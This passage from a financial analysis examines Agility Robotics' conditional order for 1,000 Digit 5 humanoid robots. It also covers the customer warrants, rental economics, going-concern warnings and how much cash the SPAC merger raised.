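The order Agility cites for Digit 5 is from a single customer for 1,000 robots, about fifty times as many Digits as customers appear to be using today. Sankar found the terms in a footnote to the S-4, which dates the figure to May 2026, the month before Agility announced its merger. The footnote describes the $300 million as potential value over several years, "subject to the realization of certain contractual milestones, product features and/or specifications". The customer would rent the robots for three years and receive warrants as the robots went into service.

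Agility would collect roughly $300 million only if Digit 5 met the conditions, the customer took all 1,000 robots, and each one stayed for the full term.

### How the figure adds up

Agility's illustrative rent for a Digit 5 is $8,500 a month, so:

1,000 robots × 36 months × $8,500 = $306 million

That is close enough to the announced figure to suggest that the contract's rent is about the same as in Agility's illustrations, although Crowe reports that Agility cautioned that actual prices could differ from them. Dividing $300 million by 36,000 robot-months gives a rent of $8,333 a month per robot. If the $300 million also includes the one-time deployment fee of about $25,000 per rented robot, the rent is about $7,640 a month, 10% below the illustrated rent.

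The calculation counts a full 36 months for every robot, which is correct if each robot's three years begin on the day it starts work. If the contract instead runs for three years from a single date, robots that arrive late will bring in less revenue. Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s by autumn, so many of the 1,000 would arrive late. The customer may also take fewer robots or stop early.

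| Outcome | Rent at $8,500 a month |
|---|---|
| 1,000 robots for 36 months each | $306 million |
| 1,000 robots arriving evenly over the first year, all leaving at month 36 | $255 million |
| 1,000 robots arriving evenly over the first two years, all leaving at month 36 | $204 million |
| 1,000 robots for 12 months each | $102 million |
| 100 robots for 36 months each | $31 million |

Because this is a rental contract, Agility also has to pay for the robots before it collects any rent, which is why Sankar calls the order book "a capital commitment".

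### Who the customer is

The customer is a related party. Under US accounting rules, a company's related parties include its directors and senior executives, anyone who owns more than 10% of its votes, and anyone who can significantly influence how it is run. Companies have to disclose dealings with these parties because the two sides may agree on terms that strangers would not. For example, a shareholder might pay a high price to help the company's accounts, or get a low one as a favour. Investors can't assume that the price and terms came from ordinary bargaining, though the label doesn't imply that either side was favoured.

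GeekWire reported in June that the filings released with the merger did not disclose the customer's identity. Sankar and Crowe do not name the customer in their writing about the S-4, and neither does Nexithon Technologies in its later account of the prospectus. Accounting rules require companies to name a related party only if readers need the name to understand the relationship, so Agility may be able to keep the customer's name private for some time.

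Several of Agility's backers run factories or warehouses where a humanoid could work, so the list of backers is not enough to identify the customer. In June an Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had completed multiple pilots with Amazon and looked forward to working with it again once the next robot launched. Agility could have said this whether Amazon had ordered 1,000 robots or none.

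The customer's identity matters because it affects how many robots each site would have to run. A customer with 200 warehouses could meet the order with five robots in each, which is about the scale at which Digit works today. If the customer had only four factories, each would need 250, more than ten times as many Digits as anyone has yet run in one building. Investors would also want to know whether the customer has used Digit before and whether it can afford about $100 million a year in rent.

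### What Digit 5 has to achieve

The S-4's footnote lists three kinds of conditions but, according to Sankar, gives no details about them. The examples below show what such conditions usually cover.

A contractual milestone is normally an event with a deadline, such as delivering the first robots, completing a trial or having 100 robots at work. If Agility misses one, the customer might delay the next batch, pay less or gain the right to end the contract. The contract dates from May or earlier, and in September the S-4 still gave the launch date as the end of 2026. If the customer's deadlines followed that schedule, Agility may have had to renegotiate them when it moved early access to 2027.

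The most obvious product feature is the ability to work near people without barriers, which is Agility's main reason for making Digit 5. If the contract requires this, the customer could refuse 1,000 robots that walk and lift well but still need a workcell. The customer could also insist on outside certification, which might delay the order until the ISO standard is finished.

Specifications are numerical performance requirements, such as a 50-pound payload or 90 minutes of work per charge. A robot can have a feature and still fail to meet a specification. For example, Digit 5 might detect people reliably but stop so often in a busy aisle that it moves fewer totes per hour than specified.

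The phrase "and/or" leaves it unclear whether Agility has to satisfy every condition. Who decides whether Agility has satisfied them matters even more. If the contract sets an objective test, such as moving 95 of every 100 totes unaided for a month, the customer has to take the robots once Digit 5 passes. If the contract requires only that the customer be satisfied, the customer has something close to an option to buy, although American courts generally expect it to judge in good faith.

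### Whether the customer can cancel

How much of the $300 million the customer must pay depends on the contract's terms for cancellation, minimum purchases and deposits. Sankar and Crowe report none of these terms, and neither cites a filed copy of the contract. US rules require a listed company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends, but the company may redact terms that are immaterial and that it keeps confidential.

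凤凰网's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), a Chinese article on the S-4, reports that Agility will grant the warrants if the customer orders at least 1,000 robots. Taken literally, this means the customer has not yet committed to that minimum. But the customer may have already ordered 1,000 robots, and the condition may be there to withhold the warrants if it later cuts the order to, say, 900.

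Scott Stevens, founder of the investment firm Grays Peak Capital, warns in ION Analytics' *Agility Robotics tests public desire for humanoids* that companies in the sector often overstate their backlogs and that most customers can "cancel at any time". He would give minimal weight to orders for a product still in development, and questions how a contract can be binding before the robot has shipped.

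Stevens's remark about cancellation is about the industry, so it doesn't establish what this contract allows. His doubt about unshipped products is overstated. All Nippon Airways ordered 50 Boeing 787s in 2004, more than five years before the aircraft first flew. Aircraft contracts can bind both sides that early because the airline pays a deposit and instalments before delivery, and the manufacturer usually owes compensation if delivery is late. A robot order could work the same way, but there is no public evidence that Agility's does.

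Agility has taken a deposit before. According to Sankar, an unnamed investor paid 35% in advance in 2024, or $367,500, for five robots that cost $1.05 million in total. A rental customer would not normally pay so large a share up front, but even three months' rent on 1,000 robots would be $25.5 million. A company trying to convince investors that its order was solid would have had good reason to advertise a payment of that size.

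### From a letter of intent to revenue

Companies describe future business in several ways, which differ in how much the customer owes.

| Stage | What the customer has agreed to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Nothing yet, though it may be in talks | The "over 30 customers" that Agility cited in July |
| Letter of intent | To negotiate or hold trials, usually with no duty to buy | GXO and Apptronik, for up to 1,000 Apollo robots |
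| Conditional order | To buy or rent if the supplier meets certain conditions | The 1,000 Digit 5s |
| Firm order | To pay for a set quantity on set terms, usually with a penalty for backing out | Probably the investor's five robots, given the deposit |
| Recognised revenue | The supplier has delivered and can record the sale | The $1,040,360 that Agility recorded from that investor in 2025 |

Backlog is the total value of orders that a company has accepted but not yet filled. Accounting rules do not define the term, so a company may count only firm orders or include conditional ones too. Agility's backlog is more than $300 million if it counts its 1,000-robot order, but could be close to zero if it counts only what a customer must pay whatever happens.

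Accounts prepared under US rules include a stricter measure called remaining performance obligations, which is the price of work that a company has contracted to do but has not yet done. It generally excludes periods that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty and fees that are too uncertain to count. If Agility reports about $300 million of these obligations in its 2026 annual accounts, investors can be fairly confident that the customer is contractually committed. A much smaller figure would be harder to interpret, because companies are allowed to omit some services that they bill as they provide them.

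For now the contract is best described as a conditional order. It is formally stronger than GXO's letter of intent with Apptronik, since the customer has signed a contract for a set number of robots and a set term. In practice the two agreements may differ little, because GXO will take Apollos only if the trials succeed, and Agility's customer will take Digits only if the robot has the right features and meets its specifications. If that customer can also leave without a penalty, the contract gives Agility little more security than a letter of intent would.

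Even when the robots arrive, revenue will come slowly. Sankar notes that Agility treats its rentals as service contracts because the customer pays for a working Digit and does not control a particular machine. A robot that starts work in June 2027 would therefore add about $8,500 to that month's revenue, plus any deployment fee, rather than the $306,000 it contributes to the headline figure. The remaining payments depend on Agility keeping the robot working. A lender would see the same weakness if Agility tried to borrow against the contract, because no other company could maintain the robots if Agility failed.

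### What the warrants are worth

A warrant lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the shares trade at $10 and the exercise price is one cent, the warrant is worth almost $10. If the exercise price is also $10, the holder would gain nothing by using the warrant today, but it still has some value because the shares may rise.

According to 凤凰网, Agility will give the customer 453 warrants per robot, or 453,000 for 1,000 robots. The customer earns the right to use them in proportion to the number of robots deployed. These are separate from the warrants that the SPAC sold to the public, which trade on Nasdaq as AGLTW.

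To value the customer's warrants, an investor has to know which shares they cover. In the merger, each share in the old, private Agility became 9.202 shares in the listed company, as secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026) reports. Agility was still private when it agreed the contract, so the warrants probably covered old shares, and merger agreements usually convert warrants at the same ratio as shares. On that assumption:

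453,000 × 9.202 ≈ 4.17 million new shares

4.17 million × $10 ≈ $41.7 million

That would be about 14% of the order's value, but only if the exercise price is also near zero, and 凤凰网 does not report the exercise price. Companies that reward customers with warrants sometimes set a token price and sometimes one close to the share price at the time. The table shows what the customer would gain by exercising all the warrants at once under different assumptions.

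| Shares covered | Exercise price per new share | Share price | Gain | Part of $306 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Near zero | $10 | $41.7 million | 13.6% |
| Old | Near zero | $11.51, the first day's close | $48.0 million | 15.7% |
| Old | $5 | $10 | $20.8 million | 6.8% |
| Old | $10 | $10 | Nothing | 0% |
| New | Near zero | $10 | $4.5 million | 1.5% |

The $42 million figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for a generous contract, and the true value could be far lower. Other shareholders lose little in every case, because even 4.17 million new shares would add only 1.7% to the 242.1 million that existed after the merger.

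In the generous case, the customer would receive about $41,700 in shares per robot, nearly five months' rent. That is a welcome discount, but a poor reason to rent a robot the customer doesn't otherwise want. Three years' rent is $306,000, and the shares would have to trade above $73 for the warrants alone to cover it.

If the warrants vest as soon as a robot goes into service and the customer can return the robot at any time, the customer could collect the shares and then send the robot back. At $10 a share, the warrants would cover the $25,000 deployment fee and about two months' rent. A minimum rental period would close this loophole, as would a clause that cancels the warrants for robots returned early. The cancellation terms therefore matter to Agility's shareholders as well as to anyone judging the order.

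### Why the warrants reduce revenue

When a US company gives a customer cash or shares, it has to subtract their value from revenue unless the customer provides a separate good or service in return. For example, a shop that sells a coat for $100 and gives the buyer $14 in cash has $86 in revenue. Without this rule, a company could inflate its sales by giving shares to a customer and recording the customer's full payment as revenue.

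Sankar quotes Agility's own policy, which is to record customer warrants "as a reduction of the transaction price (and therefore net sales) upon vesting". If the warrants were worth $41,700 per robot, the effect would be:

$306,000 − $41,700 = $264,300 per robot over three years

$264,300 ÷ 36 ≈ $7,340 a month

The customer would still pay $8,500 a month in cash, but Agility would report about $264 million in revenue from the whole order instead of $306 million. The actual deduction may be smaller. Companies generally value these warrants as of the day they grant them, and Agility's shares had no market price in May, so the company has to estimate their value.

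If Agility subtracts the full value of a robot's warrants when the robot goes into service, the deduction will exceed the $25,500 of rent from the robot's first three months. Revenue would then look surprisingly low in quarters when Agility deploys many robots, and better in later ones. But Agility may not have decided on the method. 凤凰网 quotes the S-4's statement that "The Company is still evaluating the accounting for this transaction". The article takes "the Company" to mean the customer, but in a company's own accounts the term means the company itself, so Agility has yet to decide.

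Plug Power, an American maker of hydrogen fuel cells, had an extreme version of this problem. In 2017 it granted Amazon warrants for up to 55 million shares, which were to vest as Amazon spent up to $600 million on its products. Plug's share price then rose steeply. At the end of 2020 Plug waived the remaining conditions, so the last warrants vested at once. It had to subtract about $400 million from revenue, leaving its reported revenue for the year negative. Yet Amazon was running forklifts on Plug's fuel cells, which shows that warrants can make a supplier's revenue very hard to interpret even when the customer's demand is real.

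### "Secured", "booked" and "committed"

Agility has described the same order in several ways since June.

- In June, the investor filings that accompanied the merger announcement cited "committed" multi-year orders and put the conditions in the fine print, as GeekWire reported.
- In July, Agility Robotics announced a new office in Fremont, California, and wrote that it had "already secured" the orders, subject to "certain contractual milestones".
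- ION Analytics describes Agility as citing "booked" multi-year revenue in its transaction filings.
- The S-4, in September, had the fullest version, with potential value that depended on milestones, features and specifications.
- In October, summaries by secwatch.observer of two further filings again referred to "committed" orders, and mentioned no conditions.

This does not show that Agility dropped its caution as the shareholder vote approached, because it was already using "committed" in June. The October summaries are also weak evidence that the conditions had disappeared, because software wrote them and could easily have left out a footnote.

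More seriously, the Fremont announcement mentions milestones but leaves out features and specifications. A reader who sees only "contractual milestones" will probably think of deadlines and assume that the money will arrive eventually. Under the fuller wording, Agility could finish Digit 5 and deliver it on time, and the customer still might not have to take it.

Calling the order "committed" is defensible if the customer must accept robots that pass an agreed test, but misleading if the customer can decline them anyway. "Booked revenue" is harder to defend either way, because Agility cannot record revenue from robots it has not delivered. Agility acknowledged in the fine print in June that the figure "is not a measure of current period revenue".

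### A serious customer or a cheap option

There are good reasons to take the order seriously. The customer has close ties to Agility and may have seen test results that outsiders have not, so it may be better able to judge whether Digit 5 will work. It seems to have agreed to pay close to Agility's standard rent rather than getting an insider discount. The warrants reward it for putting robots to work, not for signing the order. If humanoids turn out to be useful, reserving 1,000 of them early will put it ahead of competitors who have to wait.

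A sceptic could see the same contract as an investor's option on an unfinished product. If the customer has paid no deposit and can leave freely, it has risked almost nothing, and it may have gained from the announcement. Suppose it owned 5% of Agility, a stake worth $125 million at the merger price. If the order raised the company's value by a tenth, the customer would be $12.5 million better off before any robots arrived. A rental order also helps the valuation, because buyers of robotics companies pay more for rental businesses than for makers of standalone hardware, Nick Banich of Miebach Consulting told ION Analytics. The order was in place by May, in time to support the valuation that Agility and Churchill XI announced in June.

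Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can want robots and also benefit from a higher share price. The public terms fit a customer that has a real interest in Digit 5 but is sensibly avoiding large commitments until it sees the finished robot. For an investor in Agility, this makes most of the $300 million only a possibility, and the first hundred robots at work will be far better evidence than the contract.

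It may be possible to work out that number from Agility's accounts even if the company and its customer don't announce it. The customer's warrants vest at a rate of 453 per robot deployed, so if a future filing gives the number of vested customer warrants, dividing it by 453 will give the number of robots in service. If Agility restates the warrants in new shares because of the merger, the divisor will be about 4,169.

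## What one robot costs, earns and replaces

A customer can rent a Digit 5 for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, or buy one and pay for those separately. Crowe reports illustrative prices for both options from the S-4, and the three-year totals use those prices.

| | Rental | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $25,000 for deployment | $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment |
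| Each year | $102,000 | $36,000 for software and maintenance |
| Total over three years | $331,000 | $328,000 |
| Total over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |

Buying is much cheaper than renting over five years, but the two cost almost the same over three. Leaving aside interest and resale value, buying makes sense only if the customer expects the robot to stay useful for more than three years. Because the product is so new, most customers will probably prefer to rent.

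According to Sankar, the only price in the S-4 that a buyer has agreed to pay is $210,000 per robot, for five robots (presumably Digit 4s) ordered by an investor in Agility. That is close to the price Agility suggests for Digit 5, but a shareholder may be more willing to pay it than an ordinary customer.

There is less evidence for the $8,500 monthly rent. Agility's 2025 revenue from rentals, training and other services combined was $213,349. GXO has three Digits, and renting three for the whole year at $8,500 a month each would have brought in $306,000. GXO therefore either paid a lower rent or had fewer robots for much of the year.

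### What a robot costs Agility

Agility expects the parts for a Digit 5 to cost about $150,000 at launch, delivery and installation about $15,000, and software and maintenance $15,000 a year. These costs total $240,000 over the robot's assumed five-year life. Sankar calculates that Agility would have $295,000 left from a rented robot and $160,000 from one it sold.

Digit 4's parts cost about $125,000, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the figures that chief financial officer Michael Beer presented to investors in October. The analysis attributes Digit 5's higher parts cost to its additional sensors and safety computers.

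Agility wants to cut the cost of each robot's parts to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year, and to $30,000 when it makes 10,000. Beer's plan relies on redesigned actuators (the motor and gearbox units that move the joints), cheaper standard parts, and volume discounts. The actuators account for about a quarter of the parts cost, and the discounts should save about 20%. If Agility halved the cost of the actuators and got the full discount on everything, the parts would still cost about $105,000. It would need to cut that by almost another 30% to reach $75,000. That may be possible, but about three-quarters of Digit's nearly 6,000 parts come from American suppliers, and switching to cheaper foreign suppliers would undermine Agility's promotion of Digit as an American product.

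The maintenance allowance of $15,000 per robot also looks tight. A technician who costs $100,000 a year would have to look after at least seven robots to stay within it, before Agility bought spare parts or replacement batteries. That is easy with 100 robots in one building, but hard with three in Georgia and three in Ontario.

### Payback with the missing costs

Agility says it will recover the cost of a rented robot in about a year and a half. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！* (2026) points out that Agility measures only how long it takes for revenue to exceed the cost of parts:

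$150,000 ÷ $8,500 ≈ 17.6 months

A fuller calculation adds the $15,000 that Agility spends on deployment, subtracts the $25,000 the customer pays for it, and takes $1,250 a month for service out of the rent:

($150,000 + $15,000 − $25,000) ÷ ($8,500 − $1,250) ≈ 19.3 months

The missing costs add less than two months because the customer's deployment fee more than covers Agility's deployment cost. Sankar's 21-month estimate appears to leave out both the fee and the deployment cost.

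Payback would be slower if costs were higher than planned. A parts list normally excludes assembly wages, and early robots take a long time to build. The table adds guesses for assembly and more expensive service, and shows how much Agility would have left per robot before paying for research, sales and management.

| Case | Payback | Left after 5 years | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's planned costs | 19 months | $295,000 | $121,000 |
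| Plus $30,000 for assembly and factory costs | 23 months | $265,000 | $91,000 |
| Plus service at twice the planned cost | 28 months | $190,000 | $46,000 |
| Planned costs, but parts at $75,000 | 9 months | $370,000 | $196,000 |

Even the third case is profitable, so the rental price leaves a reasonable margin for error on each robot. But these calculations exclude interest. At 10% interest, Beer's upper limit for the cost of borrowing, the payback period in the first case rises from 19 to about 21 months.

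### If the robot lasts three years

A shorter life hardly changes the payback period but greatly reduces the profit. On the planned costs, a robot that lasts five years has almost 41 months left to earn a profit after it has paid for itself, while one that lasts three years has fewer than 17. Shortening the robot's life by two-fifths therefore cuts Agility's profit by about three-fifths.

An early Digit 5 could plausibly last three years. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly deployed robots, by $2.8 million in 2025. Sankar suspects the company was retiring older models before they reached five years. Agility has not explained the write-down, so this is only a reasonable inference.

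The robot may also wear out sooner if customers use it as much as Agility hopes. The blog Live in the Future gives a Digit's target life as at least 20,000 working hours, or five years of two shifts a day. But Agility's estimate of customer savings assumes 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours over five years, according to 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026). At that rate, a robot reaches 20,000 hours in a little over three years. Digit 5 may well have a longer target life than earlier models, but Agility needs to show that the new legs can last 31,000 hours.

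The contract for 1,000 robots runs for three years, so Agility also faces the risk that the customer won't renew. This is much less serious than a robot wearing out. Suppose a robot comes back after three years, sits idle for four months, and then goes to a second customer for the remaining 20 months. Agility pays for deployment twice but also collects the fee twice, and ends up with $271,000 instead of $295,000, provided the second customer pays full price for a three-year-old robot. Finding such a customer could be difficult if a better model is available by then.

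### What an hour costs the customer

The rent is the same however much the customer uses the robot, so the cost per hour depends mainly on the number of hours.

| Use | Hours a month | Rent per hour | With the deployment fee spread over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours a day, 30 days | 600 | $14 | $15 |
| Two 8-hour shifts, 22 days | 352 | $24 | $26 |
| One 8-hour shift, 22 days | 176 | $48 | $52 |

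US workers who move goods by hand earned a median of $18.38 an hour in May 2025, according to official figures Sankar cites. He estimates that payroll taxes and benefits, or an agency's markup, raise the employer's cost to between $24 and $28. Agility assumes $30.50, which is high for an average warehouse but may be right in an expensive city or for a factory job. It also assumes labour costs will rise 5% a year.

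The difference changes how many hours Digit has to work to be cheaper than a person. If a person costs $30.50 an hour, a rented Digit becomes cheaper at about 68 hours a week, according to Rojas (2026) in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*. At $26 an hour, the middle of Sankar's range, the threshold rises to 79 hours, or almost two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week. A warehouse with one shift would pay about twice as much for Digit as for a person, even if the robot worked just as fast.

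People also cite much lower figures. Rojas traces an estimate of $2 an hour to a study by the consultancy Roland Berger. The study projected the running costs of humanoids made at scale and left out the cost of buying or leasing them, so the estimate doesn't help someone decide whether to rent a Digit in 2027.

### Slow robots and attendants

An hour of Digit's time is worth as much as an hour of a person's only if they do the same amount of work. A robot that works at half a person's pace costs twice as much per tote as one that matches the person's pace. The customer may also need someone to clear jams and restart robots. If an attendant who costs $26 an hour looks after ten robots, that adds $2.60 to the hourly cost of each robot.

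The table combines the two effects to show what the customer pays, excluding the deployment fee, for the amount of work a person does in an hour.

| Digit's pace compared with a person's | 600 hours a month | 352 hours | 176 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $17 | $27 | $51 |
| 80% | $21 | $33 | $64 |
| 50% | $34 | $53 | $102 |
| 20% | $84 | $134 | $254 |

Digit saves money compared with a worker who costs $26 only in the first column, and only if it works at about two-thirds of a person's pace or faster. On two shifts, it roughly breaks even at full pace. With one attendant per robot, as Schaeffler's plant seems to have had during its trial, Digit does not save money at any pace in the table.

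Agility has not published how fast Digit works. Rojas writes that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would put Digit in the 50% row if Digit is typical. 钛媒体 assumes Digit works at a fifth or a fifteenth of a person's pace and concludes that it may cost between two and seven times as much as a person for the same work. Those fractions are based partly on the low daily total at GXO, which may include a lot of waiting, so they probably understate Digit's speed. They may still be fair estimates of what GXO got for its money, because a customer pays rent while a robot waits.

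The robot's speed hardly matters in jobs where another machine sets the pace. At Schaeffler's parts washer, for example, a faster human would get no more done. Such jobs suit a slow robot best, as long as there is enough work to fill the day.

Robots can also get faster after they arrive. 虎嗅网 describes humanoids from the Chinese company 星动纪元 that handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but only about 100 when they started at a postal centre in Shenzhen, where the light was poor and the parcels were irregular. After about six months of adjustment, they reached 1,200, as many as a skilled worker. These robots do a different job from Digit, but their improvement suggests that a customer should not judge Digit by its first month. However, a robot can start at a twelfth of a person's pace, and someone has to pay the engineers who improve it.

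### What removing the barriers is worth

Agility's strongest economic argument for Digit 5 is that a robot that doesn't need a workcell can do more jobs. The savings on floor space and installation are worth less than that flexibility.

A 10-by-20-foot workcell occupies 200 square feet. If warehouse space costs $10 a square foot a year, the workcell's floor space costs $2,000 a year, or about 2% of the robot's annual rent. At that rate, floor space for 150 workcells would cost $300,000 a year, compared with $15.3 million in rent for the robots. The space may be worth more to the customer because it is usually next to a conveyor or a production line, where people and vehicles need to pass.

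Barriers, gates and the engineering work to install them might cost $30,000 per robot, though this is a guess and it is unclear whether Agility's deployment fee covers any of it. Spread over three years, that would add $833 a month, or about 10% of the rent. The customer would pay some of it again whenever the layout changed. Digit 5's parts cost $25,000 more than Digit 4's, so Agility spends roughly as much on making the robot safe without a fence as a customer might save by not building one.

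Extra working hours are worth far more. Imagine a plant that runs two shifts and has three jobs for a robot: five hours a day at a conveyor, five at a parts washer and six stacking pallets. If each job needs its own workcell and the robot can't move between them, the plant has to rent three robots:

3 × $8,500 ÷ 352 hours ≈ $72 an hour

If one Digit 5 can walk from job to job and change its hands, the plant needs only one:

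$8,500 ÷ 352 hours ≈ $24 an hour

In the second case, the robot costs a third as much per hour of work and the plant saves $17,000 a month, even though the robot is no faster and its rent is no lower. The plant saves this money only if it can schedule the jobs one after another. If the conveyor and the washer both need a robot at nine in the morning, the plant still has to rent two.

钛媒体 argues that the central commercial problem for humanoids is keeping them busy. It estimates that a Digit has so far worked between 720 and 2,400 hours a year. At the Digit 5 rent, an hour of work would cost $142 at the low end of that range and $42 at the high end. The estimate is very rough because it relies on assumptions about how many robots were at each site and how long they had been there. But it fits the other evidence that Digits spend much of their time idle.

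Working among people also adds to the cost. If Digit 5 spends a tenth of its shift avoiding people, stopping or sitting down, each hour of useful work costs $27 instead of $24. In a busy aisle, where it might lose a third of its time, the cost would be $36, and the customer would do better to put the barriers back for that job.

### Cheaper than an employee

Agility claims that Digit can cost less than the full cost of an employee. According to 钛媒体, Beer puts the robot's hourly cost at about 60% of a worker's, 50%, or even less. The arithmetic is correct if the robot works 120 hours a week at a person's pace and the worker costs $30.50 an hour.

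Agility also estimates that a customer who buys a Digit will recover the price in 1.1 years. At 120 hours a week, the robot would replace about $190,000 worth of labour in its first year, and $200,000 divided by $190,000 is about 1.1. As 虎嗅网 points out, this leaves out deployment and upkeep. With both included, and wages held constant:

$220,000 ÷ ($190,000 − $36,000) ≈ 1.4 years

That would still be an excellent investment. But if the robot works 80 hours a week and replaces a worker who costs $26 an hour, the payback period is about three years. If it also works at half a person's pace, the payback period is 12 years, more than twice the robot's assumed life.

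The customer saves this money only if it pays for fewer hours of human work. On Agility's assumptions, one Digit would do the work of about three full-time employees. But people who move totes also clear jams, notice damaged goods and help elsewhere when a truck arrives late. If a robot takes over half the work of six people, the customer has to reorganise the remaining work before it can do without three of them.

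No customer has published figures that would confirm the saving. 虎嗅网 could find no humanoid project, from any manufacturer, that had disclosed its costs, working hours, human interventions and savings together. GXO has not yet made a return on its humanoids, but its Digits are the older model, so this doesn't disprove the claim for Digit 5. Still, Agility's comparison assumes that Digit 5 will work almost twice the 68 hours a week it needs to break even at $30.50. GXO has not reported that any of its robots has reached 68 hours.

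## Agility's accounts and the money from its stock listing

In 2025 Agility was mostly a research company that sold a few robots. 凤凰网 sets out the accounts from the S-4:

| 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.78 |
| Part of revenue from related parties | 1.13 |
| Cost of sales | 4.47 |
| Research and development | 91.6 |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | 45.8 |
| Operating loss | 140 |
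| Net loss | 138 |

Research and development made up almost two-thirds of the costs, which is reasonable for a company finishing a new machine. The loss on sales is much smaller but more useful for judging the business. Agility spent $2.51 on building, deploying and servicing robots for every dollar of revenue. Sankar infers that a Digit cost well over $150,000 to build in 2025.

Revenue was almost six times the $310,300 of 2024, but most of the growth came from one shareholder's purchase of five robots, which brought in $1.04 million. That shareholder and a second investor, which paid less, are related parties and together provided 64% of the year's revenue. All other customers together paid about $650,000, roughly what Agility spent on research every two and a half days.

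In the first half of 2026 revenue fell to $174,362. At the $8,500 monthly rent for a Digit 5, that equals:

$174,362 ÷ (6 × $8,500) ≈ 3.4 robots for six months

At that rate, GXO's three robots and Toyota's first three, from April, would have brought in $229,500, so either the rent was lower or some robots earned none, as in 2025. The first-half figures were the latest known in early December 2026.

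At the end of 2025 Agility had $15.9 million of property and equipment, which according to Sankar consisted mainly of deployed robots. At $150,000 to $300,000 each, that would be roughly 50 to 100 robots, far more than the 18 at GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota on the highest counts. The difference is hard to explain. Perhaps early Digits cost much more than that, or Agility has many robots in unpaid trials. In either case, Agility earned very little rent from the robots in 2025.

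### What the auditor doubted

Accountants normally prepare a company's books assuming it will stay in business, as a "going concern". Under US rules, management has to check whether the company can pay its bills for a year after it issues the accounts. Agility's management concluded that the company's cash would not last that long. The auditor, Grant Thornton, then reported "substantial doubt" about whether Agility could stay in business.

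Management's forecast left out the merger, which still depended on a shareholder vote, so the going-concern warning was not a prediction of bankruptcy. But the doubt was well founded. Agility had $103.0 million at the end of 2025, after using $99.8 million during the year. MLQ AI's *Agility Robotics lists under AGLT as filings expose the cost of scaling humanoids* (2026) reports that operations used another $86.2 million in the first half of 2026 and mentions a second going-concern warning.

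Unless Agility raised other money in those six months, it had about $17 million left at the end of June, little more than a month's spending. It raised $100 million from investors in July, which would have lasted until about March 2027 at the first-half rate of spending. Either side could withdraw from the merger if it had not closed by 31 December, according to Humanoid.guide's *Agility Robotics SPAC deal would take Digit to Nasdaq*. If the deal had failed, Agility would have had to find new investors or make deep cuts that winter.

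### Why the merger raised less than planned

In June, Agility and Churchill XI expected the listing to raise more than $620 million. In November, they announced that it had raised about $465 million. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) breaks down that amount by source.

| Source | Expected in June | Received |
|---|---|---|
| SPAC's trust account | $420 million | $164 million |
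| Investors led by Foxconn, at $10 a share | $201 million | $201 million |
| Equity raised in July | Not in the plan | $100 million |
| Total before expenses | $621 million | $465 million |

The $465 million flatters the result, because it includes the July money. The merger itself brought in $365 million, 41% less than planned.

The whole shortfall came from redemptions, in which holders of 61.5% of the SPAC's public shares took $261.8 million out of the trust. Churchill Capital Corp XI (2025) announced that public investors had bought 41.4 million units at $10 each. Those who redeemed got back about $10.29 a share, which was their $10 plus interest, and could keep the fraction of a warrant that came with each unit. Some funds buy SPAC shares for the interest and the warrants, and rarely intend to own the company that the SPAC finds.

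Shareholders who could sell on the market for more than the $10.29 redemption price would have made more by selling. Redemptions on this scale therefore suggest that the shares were trading near that price in late October, or that large holders doubted the market could absorb millions of shares.

Holders also had a reason to leave because of the SPAC founders' shares. Founders usually pay almost nothing for these. The founders of Churchill XI had 13.8 million, according to Churchill Capital Corp XI's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). If they kept them all, the SPAC's holders and the Foxconn group together ended up with about 50.4 million shares in return for $365 million:

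$365 million ÷ 50.4 million ≈ $7.25 in cash per share

Each share brought Agility only $7.25. Without redemptions, it would have brought about $8.20, because more paying shareholders would have shared the cost of the founders' stake. Shareholders who did not redeem gave up $10.29 in cash per share, which was a fair exchange only if Agility was worth more than the agreed $2.5 billion.

### How much cash Agility has now

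The $465 million was never all in the bank at once, because Agility had been spending the July money for four months by the time the merger closed. A rough estimate of its cash on 4 November is:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2025 | 103 |
| Used by operations, January to June | −86 |
| Equity raised in July | +100 |
| Used from July to early November, at the same rate | −57 |
| Trust and Foxconn-led investment | +365 |
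| Fees for bankers, lawyers and others (a guess) | −30 |
| Cash after the merger | About 395 |

That should be enough to remove the going-concern doubt for now. If Agility publishes its next annual accounts at the end of March 2027, it will need enough cash to last until the end of March 2028. If it keeps using cash at the first-half rate, it would start that year with about $325 million and use $172 million. The doubt could return a year later if revenue hasn't grown by then.

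Agility's rate of spending matters more than its exact cash balance. It used $8.3 million in cash a month in 2025 and $14.4 million a month in the first half of 2026. Its 2025 net loss was much larger than the cash it used that year. Such gaps usually come partly from non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares and writing down old equipment. Agility's total liabilities also more than tripled in 2025, to $56.6 million, so it may have delayed some payments. If it paid those bills in early 2026, the first-half rate overstates its normal spending.

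The table starts from $395 million in November 2026 and includes no new investment. The robot cases use the assumptions set out below it.

| Case | Money lasts until about |
|---|---|
| 2025 cash use, $100 million a year | Autumn 2030 |
| 2025 net loss, if all of it were cash, $138 million a year | Autumn 2029 |
| First-half 2026 cash use, $172 million a year | Early 2029 |
| First-half rate, plus 1,000 rented robots paid for in cash | August 2028 |
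| The same, plus $30,000 of assembly costs per robot | April 2028 |
| First-half rate, plus 1,000 rented robots with $120,000 borrowed for each | Spring 2029 |

### Paying for 1,000 rented robots

Suppose Agility rents out 1,000 Digit 5s at its planned prices and costs, deploying them at an even pace over the year starting in July 2027. Suppose it also pays $150,000 for each robot's parts three months before that robot starts work.

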